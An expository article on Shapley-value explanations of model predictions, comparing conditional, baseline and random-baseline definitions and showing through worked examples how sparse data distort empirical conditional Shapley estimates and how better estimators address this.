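# Shapley values for explaining model predictions: sparse data, the choice of baseline, and Baseline Shapley

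## What must be chosen before a Shapley value can explain a prediction?

Shapley values divide a total among the parties that jointly produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory. Machine-learning researchers use them to explain individual predictions. The researchers treat the features of an input, such as income or blood pressure, as the players in the game and the model's output as the total. Each feature's attribution is its share of the output.

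Suppose a bank's model estimates an applicant's probability of default from income, existing debt and length of credit history. For one applicant it returns 0.30, the bank refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why. If the average applicant scores 0.12, attributions split the gap of 0.18 into, for example, 0.15 for debt, 0.05 for a short credit history and −0.02 for income. Researchers call the input whose prediction they want to explain, here the applicant's record, the explicand and write it x. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model of this kind on loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub. They note that refused applicants may want to know both why they were refused and what to change to get a loan.

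The gap in this example is 0.18 because the comparison is with the average applicant. If the comparison were with an approved applicant who scored 0.04, the gap would be 0.26. Explaining a linear model also requires choosing a comparison. The obvious attribution is a feature's coefficient times its value, but Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this amounts to a comparison with a feature value of zero.

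### The Shapley formula

The formula needs one ingredient: a set function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every set S of players. In the same survey Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company, where v(S) is the profit on a day when only the employees in S come to work. If employee i joins them, profit changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution to S. That amount depends on who is already at work, so the Shapley value of i averages it over all the possibilities:

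φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of players, |S| is the number of players in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out.

The factorials count the orders in which the players can arrive one at a time. In exactly |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! possible orders, the members of S arrive before i and everyone else arrives after. If all orders are equally likely, the weight on S is the probability of such an order, and φᵢ is the average change in v when i arrives. Three loan features can arrive in six orders. Debt comes first in two, after income alone in one, after credit history alone in one, and last in two, so its four marginal contributions have weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

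An exact calculation needs v for all 2ⁿ sets of features, which is more than a million sets for twenty features, so software often samples sets or orders instead. Sampling adds error, but that error does not explain why Shapley methods disagree. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) compared several methods that all compute Shapley values and found significantly different attributions for the same input even without approximation.

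### What Shapley proved

Shapley's case for the formula was a uniqueness proof. In *A value for n-person games* he set out three axioms and showed that only one rule satisfies them. Machine-learning papers usually state four, all of them about v, after subtracting a constant so that v(∅) = 0, where ∅ is the empty set:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), where N is the set of all players.
- Dummy: a player whose arrival never changes v gets nothing.
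- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every set that contains neither of them get equal shares.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.

The number of axioms differs only because Shapley's own efficiency axiom covers both the usual efficiency axiom and the rule that a player who never affects v gets zero. *Shapley value*, Sobolev's entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, restates Shapley's axiom in modern notation. If players outside a set T never affect v, the shares inside T must add up to v(T). Taking T to be everyone gives the usual efficiency axiom. If player i never affects v, T can be everyone or everyone except i. The shares add up to the same total either way, so i's share is zero.

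*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a short version of the uniqueness proof. Each non-empty set of players T has a "unanimity game", whose value is 1 if every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. In this game, the dummy axiom gives zero to players outside T, and symmetry and efficiency give each member of T an equal share, 1/|T|. Every set function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, so linearity determines the shares in every other game.

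All of this assumes that v is already defined. Shapley explicitly assumed, following von Neumann and Morgenstern, that characteristic functions, his term for v, adequately represent games. For a company, this is an assumption about profits, and one could imagine checking it by sending some of the staff home. There is no similar test for a typical loan model, because it accepts only complete records and has no output for an applicant with an income and a debt but no entry for credit history. Somebody has to decide what v({income, debt}) means, using the model, the explicand and perhaps a dataset, and Shapley's axioms don't constrain that decision.

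### Three ways to fill in the blanks

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) study three answers in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. In what follows, f is the model, and f(x_S; z) is its prediction on a composite record that takes the values of the features in S from the explicand x and the rest from another record z.

Conditional Shapley sets v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average prediction over data that match the explicand on the features in S. For the loan applicant, v({income, debt}) is the average predicted risk among people with this applicant's income and debt. The definition depends on having a reasonable number of such people, which sparse data may not include.

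Baseline Shapley (BShap) sets v(S) = f(x_S; x'), where x' is a single reference input, the baseline. If x' is an approved applicant's record, v({income, debt}) is the model's prediction for a record that combines the refused applicant's income and debt with the approved applicant's credit history. Computing this value takes one run of the model and requires no data beyond the baseline.

Random Baseline Shapley (RBShap) draws the baseline X' from a distribution D and averages the model's output over these draws, so v(S) = E[f(x_S; X')]. It fills in the missing credit history from applicants in general, whether or not their income and debt resemble the explicand's. Because the Shapley formula is linear in v, RBShap attributions equal the average of the BShap attributions over baselines drawn from D.

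Some papers call Conditional Shapley "observational" Shapley or CES, and RBShap "interventional" or "marginal" Shapley. The two agree when the features are statistically independent, because an applicant's income and debt then carry no information about the credit history, and matching on them doesn't change the average. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that the two differ for many real distributions.

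### One model, one input, three explanations

The three definitions can give different attributions even for a model with two features. Let f = 2a + b. The data contain two records, (0,0) and (1,1), each with probability one half. The explicand is (1,1), where the model returns 3.

| Method | v(∅) | v({a}) | v({b}) | v({a,b}) | Attribution to a | Attribution to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
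| RBShap | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| BShap, baseline (0,0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

For conditional Shapley, v(∅) is the average prediction over both records, (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. Only the record (1,1) has a = 1, so v({a}) = 3, and for the same reason v({b}) = 3. If a is added first, it is credited with the whole rise of 1.5 and b with nothing. If b is added first, b is credited with the 1.5 and a with nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.75, although the model weights a twice as heavily as b.

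RBShap starts from the same 1.5. For v({a}), a stays at 1 and b comes from either record, so the predictions are f(1,0) = 2 and f(1,1) = 3, which average 2.5. For v({b}), b stays at 1 and a varies, so the predictions are f(0,1) = 1 and f(1,1) = 3, which average 2. Feature a adds 1 in either order (2.5 − 1.5 or 3 − 2), and feature b adds 0.5.

BShap with baseline (0,0) needs no averaging over data. It uses only the four values f(0,0) = 0, f(1,0) = 2, f(0,1) = 1 and f(1,1) = 3, so a adds 2 and b adds 1, whichever is changed from its baseline value first.

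The methods disagree partly because they explain different quantities. BShap explains the difference between 0 and 3, while conditional Shapley and RBShap explain the difference between 1.5 and 3. But those two divide the same 1.5 and still disagree, and the unanimity games from Shapley's proof show why. With v(∅) subtracted throughout, the RBShap game is 1 times the unanimity game for {a} plus 0.5 times the one for {b}. The conditional game is 1.5 times the game for {a}, plus 1.5 times the game for {b}, minus 1.5 times the game for {a,b}. That last term is an interaction. It doesn't come from the model, since f is a plain sum, but from the data, in which a and b always agree, so once one is known, the other adds no information.

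RBShap and BShap give attributions consistent with the coefficients, but both rely on f(1,0) and f(0,1), which are predictions for records that never occur in these data. All three rows of the table satisfy Shapley's axioms, each with respect to its own v.

### How several Shapley values came to coexist

The most widely used version, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They defended it with their own uniqueness theorem for attributions that add up to the prediction. The theorem holds "for a given simplified input mapping", so it applies only after one has chosen how a set of present features becomes an input to the model. They chose the conditional expectation for this step, reasoning that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. Conditional expectations are hard to compute, so they proposed simplifying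 them by assuming that features are independent. This assumption turns the conditional v into the random-baseline v, so the paper contains two of the three set functions, the second as an approximation to the first.

The approximation became common practice. According to Marzouk and colleagues, two popular SHAP algorithms, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, typically compute interventional Shapley values (RBShap). In the example above, a user relying on the definition would expect (0.75, 0.75), but the approximation would return (1, 0.5).

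Sundararajan and Najmi circulated their objection in 2019 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020. They observed that many methods relied on Shapley's theorem for their justification but gave different outputs, "rendering the uniqueness result inapplicable", in the words of the published abstract. An earlier version of the abstract had "meaningless" in place of "inapplicable". The published word is fairer because the theorem is still true. It determines one attribution for each v, but not which v to use.

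Later work has not settled the choice either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Shapley formulations on financial and medical risk data, including two fixed baselines (all zeros and the feature means), a marginal version and a conditional one. No formulation was best on every quantitative measure. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, no formulation made decisions more accurate, though explanations made the reviewers more confident.

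### Five properties, stated for the model

Sundararajan and Najmi trace the trouble to the presence of two functions. Shapley's axioms describe v, while the person reading an explanation wants to know about f. They therefore restate the axioms as conditions on the model and its attributions:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x'), or to f(x) minus the average prediction when the method uses a distribution.
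- Dummy: a feature whose value never changes the model's output, whatever the other features are, gets zero.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes f, and the two have equal values in the explicand and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.
- Demand monotonicity: if f never decreases as a feature rises, then raising that feature's value in the explicand, with all else fixed, must not lower its attribution.

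Demand monotonicity, which has no counterpart among Shapley's axioms, comes from the economics of cost sharing. It requires that an agent who demands more never pays less as a result. Friedman and Moulin use it in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* to classify ways of dividing a joint cost among agents with different demands. Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness theorem for BShap requires demand monotonicity and a condition on units of measurement.

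Efficiency carries over from v to f because v(N) = f(x) under all three definitions. Linearity also carries over if the feature list and the distribution stay fixed, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Sundararajan and Najmi report that conditional Shapley violates linearity, but their example changes the feature list. They explain y² as a model of y alone, x as a model of x alone, and the sum as a model of both. If both features stay on the list throughout, the attributions for y² and x add up exactly to those for the sum.

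Two features can be symmetric in the model f but not in v, so their Shapley values can differ. Merrick and Taly describe a model that recommends hiring a mover only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. The model treats these two yes-or-no features identically. In their data, 50 per cent of applicants are men who lift well, 40 per cent are men who do not, and 10 per cent are women who do not. For a man who lifts well, conditional Shapley gives 0.028 to being male and 0.472 to lifting, while RBShap gives 0.05 and 0.45. Being male gets less because most applicants are male, so that feature changes the average prediction very little. BShap with a baseline of "no" on both features gives 0.5 to each.

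Sundararajan and Najmi show how conditional Shapley can violate demand monotonicity using the model f = 100x + y and three equally likely records, (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). The average prediction is 67.33. For the explicand (1,0), conditioning on y = 0 leaves one record, with a prediction of 100, and y gets an attribution of about 16.1. Raising y to 1 increases the model's output from 100 to 101, but the attribution to y drops to about −7.9, because conditioning on y = 1 brings in the record (0,1), whose prediction is only 1. A reader who compared the two explanations would conclude that a higher y lowers the score, although increasing y always raises this model's output.

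## What happens to conditional Shapley values when data are sparse?

To calculate conditional Shapley values exactly, a bank would need the joint distribution of its applicants' features, but it has only a table of past applicants. The most direct way to estimate v({income, debt}) is to treat that table as the whole population, find the rows that match the explicand exactly on income and debt, and average the model's predictions for those rows. This method is called empirical conditional Shapley. It works well when many rows match, but when few do, its attributions can bear almost no relation to the model.

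### The matching algorithm

Sundararajan and Najmi give an algorithm for this calculation. Let the matching set T_S be the rows that share the explicand's value on every feature in S. If S is empty, T_∅ is the whole table.

1. Average the model's predictions over all rows. This is v(∅). In the same pass, note which rows share the explicand's value on each feature.
2. Put the features in a random order.
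3. Take the first feature, delete every row that doesn't match the explicand on it, and average the predictions for the rows that remain. The feature's credit is the change in the average.
4. Do the same with the next feature, starting from the rows that are still there, and continue to the end of the order.
5. Repeat with all the other orders, or a random sample of them, and average each feature's credits.

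Step 4 never has to return to the full table, because adding features can only shrink the set of matching rows. Any row that matches the applicant on income, debt and credit history also matches on income and debt alone. In symbols, if S ⊆ S' then T_S' ⊆ T_S. Sundararajan and Najmi call this "downward closure", a term borrowed from the study of which items often occur together in a database. It makes the algorithm fast, especially when only a few rows match on each single feature, but the output is also least informative in that case.

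The explicand must be in the table. It matches itself on every feature, so no matching set is ever empty. Without it, the algorithm could have no rows to average. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, developed the same procedure under the name "cohort Shapley", with the option of counting near matches. If only exact matches count, the two methods are equivalent.

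*Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) gives an example in which the procedure works as it should. The data have three yes-or-no features, a, b and c, and eight rows, one for each combination of values. The model is f = a − 2b, so it ignores c. The explicand is (0,0,0), and its prediction is 0.

| Features matched | Rows left | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
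| none | 8 | −0.5 |
| a | 4 | −1 |
| b | 4 | 0.5 |
| c | 4 | −0.5 |
| a and b | 2 | 0 |
| a and c | 2 | −1 |
| b and c | 2 | 0.5 |
| a, b and c | 1 | 0 |

In the order a, b, c, matching on a moves the average from −0.5 to −1, matching on b moves it to 0, and matching on c leaves it there. So a gets a credit of −0.5, b gets 1 and c gets 0. Every other order gives the same credits. Each step keeps half the rows, and those rows are balanced on the features not yet matched, so each change in the average reflects one feature's effect on the model.

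### Why unique values lead to equal credit

Now suppose that no other row shares any of the explicand's values. Whichever feature comes first, matching on it deletes every row but the explicand. The average jumps from v(∅) to f(x) and stays there, because the matching set has nothing left to lose. The first feature therefore gets the whole difference, and all the later ones get zero. Each of the n features comes first in 1/n of the orders, so for every feature i

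φᵢ = [ f(x) − v(∅) ] / n

This formula depends on the model only through its prediction for the explicand and its average prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the features get equal credit even if the model isn't symmetric in them. This is consistent with Shapley's axioms. Under this v, every feature identifies the explicand equally well, so the symmetry axiom requires equal shares.

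Here is a small example. The model is f = 10a + b, which again ignores c, and the explicand is the first row.

| Row | a | b | c | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (explicand) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 42 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 23 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 35 |

The average prediction is 27.75, which leaves a gap of 14.25 to explain. No other row has a = 4, b = 2 or c = 1, so each feature gets 14.25/3 = 4.75.

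When RBShap draws baselines from the same four rows, feature a gets 15, because it is 1.5 above its average of 2.5 and has a coefficient of 10. Feature b is 0.75 below its average of 2.75 and gets −0.75. Feature c gets zero. By contrast, empirical conditional Shapley gives feature a less than a third as much, makes b's attribution positive, and gives c as much credit as a or b.

Empirical conditional Shapley would also give these attributions to a different model. A model that uses only c and returns 11, 42, 23 or 35 when c is 0, 1, 2 or 3 makes the same predictions for the four rows, so each feature again gets 4.75, although this model ignores a and b. The method uses only the predictions for rows in the table, so it gives the same attributions to any two models that agree on all of them. This is sometimes an advantage. Mase and colleagues could apply their method to COMPAS, a proprietary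 tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, because they had its scores and did not need access to the model.

The equal split is also fragile. If c in the second row changes from 0 to 1, all four predictions stay the same because the model ignores c. But two rows now match the explicand on c, so v({c}) = (42 + 11)/2 = 26.5. In the two orders that start with a, feature a still gets the full 14.25, and b still gets it in the two that start with b. In the two orders that start with c, feature c gets 26.5 − 27.75 = −1.25, and whichever of a and b comes next gets 42 − 26.5 = 15.5. Averaging over the six orders gives about 7.33 to a, 7.33 to b and −0.42 to c. Changing a value that the model ignores, in a row other than the explicand's, has raised the credit for a by more than half and made the credit for c negative.

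A user who samples orders may not notice that anything is wrong. If the exact attributions are equal and the software draws ten random orders, a feature that comes first in five of them gets half the gap, and a feature that never comes first gets nothing. The result looks like a ranking of the features, but the differences are due only to chance.

In *What makes you unique?*, Seiler, Mase and Owen (2021) use Shapley values to measure how much each variable helps to identify a person. They show that if someone adds a column that identifies everyone by itself, such as a row number, any variable that comes after it in an order contributes nothing, because the matching set is already down to one row. On average, this halves the weight on the other variables' contributions.

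The same reasoning applies to predictions. If we add a row number to the eight-row table above, the credits for a and b halve, from −0.5 to −0.25 and from 1 to 0.5. Feature c stays at zero, and the row number gets the remaining 0.25, half of the 0.5 gap. Few analysts would use a row number as a feature, but an exact timestamp or an income recorded to the cent can have the same effect.

### How quickly matches run out

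In their survey of algorithms, Chen and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet. Very few people in a dataset will have exactly that height, and perhaps only the explicand does. Coarser measurements give more matches, but the number falls by a constant factor with each feature added. If a table has 442 rows, and its features are independent and each divide the rows equally among ten bins, then about 44 rows match the explicand on one feature, 4.4 on two and 0.44 on three.

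The 0.44 is the expected number of chance matches, in addition to the explicand, which always matches. On these assumptions, the chance that no other row matches on a given set of three features is about 64 per cent. Ten features have 1,024 possible sets, and 968 of them contain three features or more, so for most sets v(S) is usually f(x). In a typical order, the first two or three features share the whole gap and the rest get nothing, however the model uses them. Getting about ten chance matches on three features would take 10,000 rows, and getting ten on all ten features would take 100 billion.

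Real features are usually correlated, which slows the decline in matches, since people who match on weight are more likely to match on waist size too. But matches become scarce even in very large datasets. Seiler and colleagues studied about 7.5 million registered voters in North Carolina using ZIP code, age, race, gender and party. They measured in bits how much each variable shrinks the set of matching voters, where one bit halves the set. The five variables' average scores add up to 17.8 bits, enough to cut 7.5 million people to about 32. With ten or twenty features, many of these voters would have no match.

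Data aren't always sparse, though. The COMPAS analysis by Mase and colleagues covered 5,278 defendants and used only coarse features: two racial groups, gender, three age bands, five bands for prior arrests, and whether the charge was a felony. These features have 120 possible combinations, an average of 44 defendants per combination. The defendants aren't evenly spread, but a typical defendant still matches many others on every feature.

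The estimate of v(S) is biased towards f(x) even when other rows match, because the average includes the explicand. If k other rows match, the explicand makes up 1/(k + 1) of the average, or a fifth when k is four, so the bias grows as the matching set shrinks. In their 2019 paper, Mase and colleagues concede that averages over a very small number of people may be "poorly determined", but they consider them much better determined than a model's predictions for extreme or impossible inputs. This is a reasonable defence of an average over a handful of different people, but it is much weaker when only the explicand is left. The average then has no noise, but it equals f(x) regardless of the true conditional expectation.

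### The diabetes study

Sundararajan and Najmi tested the method on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients from the scikit-learn software library. It has ten features: age, sex, body mass index (BMI), average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements, labelled s1 to s6. The outcome measures how far the disease had progressed a year later. They trained a linear model on three-quarters of the data using Lasso, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of less useful features to zero. The model explained 35 per cent of the variance. It kept only three features, with coefficients of 399 for BMI, 291 for s5 and 4.9 for blood pressure.

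The other seven features are dummies, so the prediction doesn't depend on a patient's age or s2. Sundararajan and Najmi plotted attributions for 20 explicands. BShap, with each feature's average as the baseline, gave the seven unused features exactly zero, as it must for a linear model that leaves them out. Empirical conditional Shapley gave them nonzero attributions, and its attributions generally looked very different from BShap's.

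If every value in an explicand's row were unique, each of the ten features would get a tenth of the gap, and the seven unused ones would together get 70 per cent of it. The real values are not all unique. Sex has only two values here, so about half the patients match on it, and some of the other measurements repeat. But adding a random amount to each measurement, far too small to matter medically, would make every value unique. The model's predictions and BShap's attributions would hardly change, but under the equal-credit formula, empirical conditional Shapley would now give all ten features the same credit.

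Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a small random forest, which averages the predictions of two decision trees and explained 38 per cent of the variance. One tree uses BMI, s5 and s6, and the other uses only BMI and s5. When they computed attributions for each tree over its own features, the average of the two sets did not equal the forest's attributions. As in their example with y² and x, the mismatch comes from changing the feature list, and they acknowledge that it goes away if s6 is on the list for both trees.

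The choice of which features to list can matter a great deal when data are sparse. In the extreme case where every value is unique, BMI would get half of the second tree's gap if the list were BMI and s5, but only a third if s6 were added, even though that tree never uses s6. An analyst could make any feature look unimportant by adding enough irrelevant columns.

The study covers only one dataset, two models and 20 explicands. It found no significant failures of demand monotonicity, and it could not have found a failure of symmetry because neither model was symmetric in its features. A more serious limitation is that the credit for unused features could come from the shortage of matching patients, from correlation between features, or both. If s4 tends to be high in patients with a high s5, then learning a patient's s4 changes the expected prediction, and even a perfect calculation of conditional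 Shapley values would give s4 some credit. Whether that credit is a mistake is a separate question. The plot of attributions doesn't show how much of the credit comes from each source.

### Too few rows, or rare values?

People use "sparse" both for a table with too few rows and for a population in which the explicand's values are rare. Collecting more data can help with a small table, but the explicand's values will still be rare in the population.

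*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how a shortage of matching rows can affect conditional Shapley values. The model is f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, which doesn't use the third feature, x₃. All three features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The explicand is (3, −3, 10), and its prediction is 60. Because the features are independent, knowing that x₃ = 10 gives no information about x₁ or x₂, so the true v({x₃}) is the average prediction, 0. The correct conditional Shapley values are 30, 30 and 0.

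In a sample, however, no other row has x₃ equal to exactly 10, or x₁ equal to exactly 3, so the matching algorithm gives each feature about 20. Yeh and colleagues observed this equal split in their simulation. The error comes entirely from the estimate. Although 10 is ten standard deviations from the mean, the correct credit for x₃ is zero however extreme its value.

Chen and colleagues write that averaging over exact matches gives the right conditional expectation as the number of rows goes to infinity. That is true for features with a limited number of possible values, such as the yes-or-no features above, but not for continuous features measured without rounding, because the chance that two rows agree exactly is zero. Ten million rows would still produce 20, 20 and 20. To benefit from more data, an analyst has to count near matches or use some other estimator.

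Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the explicand's values are rare in the population itself. The features are x and y, and only three records are possible: (5,5), which has a small probability ε, and (1,1) and (1,2), which share the rest equally. The model is f = y², which ignores x. For the explicand (5,5), the prediction is 25, while the average prediction is close to 2.5. Since x = 5 implies y = 5, v({x}) and v({y}) are both 25, and each feature gets about 11.25.

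The credit is split equally here, as in the four-row example, but this time there is no estimation error. The distribution is known and the conditional expectations are exact, so more records would not change the answer. The shares are equal because x = 5 and y = 5 always occur together. The rarity of (5,5) affects only the size of the shares. Each feature gets exactly 11.25 × (1 − ε), so if (5,5) made up half the population, x and y would still get equal credit, but half as much. An objection to the credit for x is therefore an objection to conditional Shapley itself, which a better estimator would not resolve.

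With real data, it is often hard to tell which of these situations applies. In a second version of their example, Mase and colleagues remove the row (1,1,0) from the eight-row table. The average prediction becomes −3/7, and the average over rows with c = 0 becomes −1/3. The attributions change from −0.5, 1 and 0 to about −0.55, 0.95 and 0.03, so feature c now gets a little credit even though the model ignores it.

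Mase and colleagues remove the row because they suppose that the combination is impossible, just as nobody can have a firstborn son and no children. If so, c carries information about a and b, and 0.03 is its exact conditional Shapley value. But if (1,1,0) is as common as the other combinations and the sample happened to miss it, the correct value is zero and 0.03 is sampling error. The seven remaining rows are identical in the two cases, so we need a further assumption about the population to tell which case holds. This uncertainty is usual in practice. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional distribution as typically unknown, so anyone who wants conditional Shapley values has to approximate it.

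## Do better estimates of the conditional expectation solve the sparsity problem?

Better estimates solve part of the problem. Estimators other than exact matching can use rows that don't match the explicand, but each requires an assumption about how those rows relate to the explicand. Good ones remove most of the false credit in Yeh and colleagues' example, where the explicand is (3, −3, 10) and exact matching gives 20 to a feature the model doesn't use. But some unused features get credit even under the exact conditional expectation, so a better estimate can't remove that credit.

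Most estimators use one of two methods. Some estimate the distribution of the features outside S, draw values from it to complete the explicand's record, and average the model's predictions. Others train a regression to predict the model's output directly from the features in S.

### Averaging over nearby rows

The smallest change to exact matching is to accept near matches, which Sundararajan and Najmi tried in their diabetes study. They counted a patient as matching on a feature if the patient's value was within 0.1 standard deviations of the explicand's, then repeated the calculation with 0.2. The attributions changed with the width of the window, including the attribution for s2, a feature the linear model ignores. This smoothing made the method less sensitive to noise, but they wrote that it was "still unclear how much smoothing to do".

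By a rough count, a wider window helps little. If the features are independent and normally distributed, and the explicand is average on all of them, the 0.1 window matches about 35 of the 442 patients (8 per cent) on one feature, 2.8 on two and 0.2 on three. The 0.2 window matches 70, 11 and 1.8. Unusual patients have fewer matches. With the 0.1 window, someone two standard deviations above the mean on a feature has about five matches on that feature. A wider window also brings in patients whose predictions differ because their values on S differ.

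Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, replaced the window with weights that fall smoothly with distance. A row at distance D from the explicand, measured on the features in S and scaled by their spread and correlations, gets the weight

w = exp(−D² / 2σ²)

The bandwidth σ controls how fast the weights fall with distance. With σ = 0.1 and one feature in S, a row 0.1 standard deviations away gets a weight of 0.61, and a row 0.3 away gets 0.01.

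Another difference is that Aas and colleagues replace each neighbour's values on S with the explicand's before running the model and averaging the predictions, whereas Sundararajan and Najmi average the neighbours' own predictions. In Yeh and colleagues' example, where f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, this replacement gives every record used to compute v({x₁}) an x₁ of 3. Neighbours chosen for their x₃ keep their own x₁ and x₂, which average about zero. The credit for x₃ is noisy when there are few neighbours, but it centres on zero instead of 20, provided the explicand isn't one of its own neighbours.

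With a small bandwidth σ, the estimate relies on a few close rows, so it varies a lot from sample to sample. Increasing σ reduces this variation but gives more weight to rows unlike the explicand, which introduces bias if the features are dependent. As σ grows without limit, all rows get equal weight and the method becomes RBShap. Aas and colleagues tried both a fixed σ of 0.1 and a σ chosen by a statistical criterion that penalises overfitting. The criterion did better in their simplest experiment, but it is slow because its full form needs a new σ for every set and every explicand.

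Even with a good bandwidth, the method worked well only when S contained about three features or fewer. For larger sets, Aas and colleagues switched to the parametric methods described below. With ten features, 847 of the 1,022 sets other than the empty and full ones contain more than three features. In their fraud study, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used sampling weighted towards nearby rows for the conditional version. They left out methods that need a generative model because these are often too slow for live decisions.

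### Assuming a shape for the distribution

A parametric method assumes that the data follow a known type of distribution. The simplest choice is a multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution. If income and debt follow one, the expected debt of someone with a given income lies on a straight line:

expected debt = mean debt + slope × (income − mean income)

The slope is the covariance of the two features divided by the variance of income. Aas and colleagues use the general version of this formula, which allows any number of features on either side, and the matching formula for the spread. They then draw values for the missing features and average the model's predictions.

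This method uses every row to estimate the means and covariances, so no row has to resemble the explicand. With ten features, there are 10 means and 55 variances and covariances to estimate, and these determine the conditional distributions for all the sets. In Yeh and colleagues' example, if the covariances were estimated from 1,000 other rows, the method would typically give x₃ a credit within about 2 of the correct value, zero. With 100,000 rows, the typical error would be about 0.2.

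The Gaussian assumption may be wrong, so Aas and colleagues also tried a Gaussian copula, which converts each feature to a normal scale by rank, applies the Gaussian formula and converts the results back. This method allows each feature to have any distribution, but still assumes that the dependence between features is Gaussian. Neither method handles categories such as occupation unless someone first turns them into numbers.

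Aas and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data with known Shapley values, using 2,000 training rows at a time and 1,000 explicands in total. With a linear model and three normal features, the independence assumption worked well at zero correlation. Once the correlation passed 0.05, every other method was more accurate, and the Gaussian method was generally the best. The Gaussian method assumes normal features, so these data favored it, but the independence assumption was also the least accurate when the features were skewed and heavy-tailed.

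### Using the counts in a decision tree

TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, has a "path-dependent" option that needs no data beyond the counts stored in the tree. At a split on a feature in S, the algorithm follows the explicand's branch. At any other split it follows both branches, weighting each by the share of training rows that went that way.

This accounts for only some of the dependence between features. Suppose the features (a,b) are (0,0) in 40 per cent of rows, (1,1) in 40 per cent, (0,1) in 10 per cent and (1,0) in 10 per cent. The model is f = 2a + b, the explicand is (1,1), and the average prediction is 1.5. One tree can compute f by splitting on a and then on b, and another can compute the same f by splitting on b first.

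| Method | v({a}) | v({b}) | Attribution to a | Attribution to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditional Shapley | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| RBShap | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Path-dependent, a split first | 2.8 | 2 | 1.15 | 0.35 |
| Path-dependent, b split first | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

In the tree that splits on a first, v({a}) is correct because the algorithm follows the branch with a = 1, where four in five rows have b = 1. For v({b}), the algorithm must pass the split on a before it reaches b. Half of all rows go each way at that split, so it gives a = 0 and a = 1 equal weight, although four in five rows with b = 1 also have a = 1. The result is further from the exact answer than RBShap's. The other tree makes the opposite mistake and ranks b above a. More data would not help, because the counts are already exact.

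Scott Lundberg, who helped develop TreeSHAP, told Sundararajan and Najmi that the algorithm assumes features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". But both trees in this example record the joint distribution perfectly, and TreeSHAP still gets one of the two conditional expectations wrong.

In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in real data. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs. Path-dependent TreeSHAP roughly followed RBShap rather than conditional Shapley. Trees tend to split on predictive features first, and TreeSHAP gave the most predictive feature more credit than conditional Shapley did, and the others somewhat less.

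### Generative models and surrogates

Frye and colleagues proposed two neural-network estimators for data with many features or complicated dependence among them. The generative estimator is based on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a short code and reconstructs the record from it. A second encoder is trained to predict the code from part of a record. Given only an applicant's income and debt, this encoder produces several plausible codes, and the decoder turns each into a complete applicant. The average prediction for these applicants is the estimate of v({income, debt}).

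The completed records are not guaranteed to keep the values that S fixes. Yeh and colleagues trained such a network on small photographs and found that its completions did not match the visible pixels, for example in the colour of a truck or the shape of a dog's ear. Copying the known pixels back would remove the mismatch, but the generated part could still belong to a different picture.

The other estimator is a surrogate model g, which takes only the features in S and predicts the original model's output. Frye and colleagues hid random sets of features from g and trained it to minimise the average of (f(x) − g(x_S))². This works because the conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error. Unlike the generative model, a surrogate needs retraining for each model to be explained.

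On the drug data, Frye and colleagues could compare both estimators with exact matching, because with ten yes-or-no features there are enough matching rows. The exact conditional expectation had an error of 0.0436, since part of a record doesn't fully determine the prediction. The surrogate's error was 0.0441, the generative model's 0.0536, and RBShap's 0.0634. The surrogate removed about 97 per cent of RBShap's avoidable error, and the generative model about half. The surrogate also did best on the other three datasets, but the lowest possible error for those was unknown.

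### Why a perfect fit brings back exact matching

Yeh and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that a surrogate reproduces exact matching if it minimises its training error completely.

1. For a given S, sort the training rows into groups with identical values on S.
2. The surrogate's only input is those values, so it must return one number for each group.
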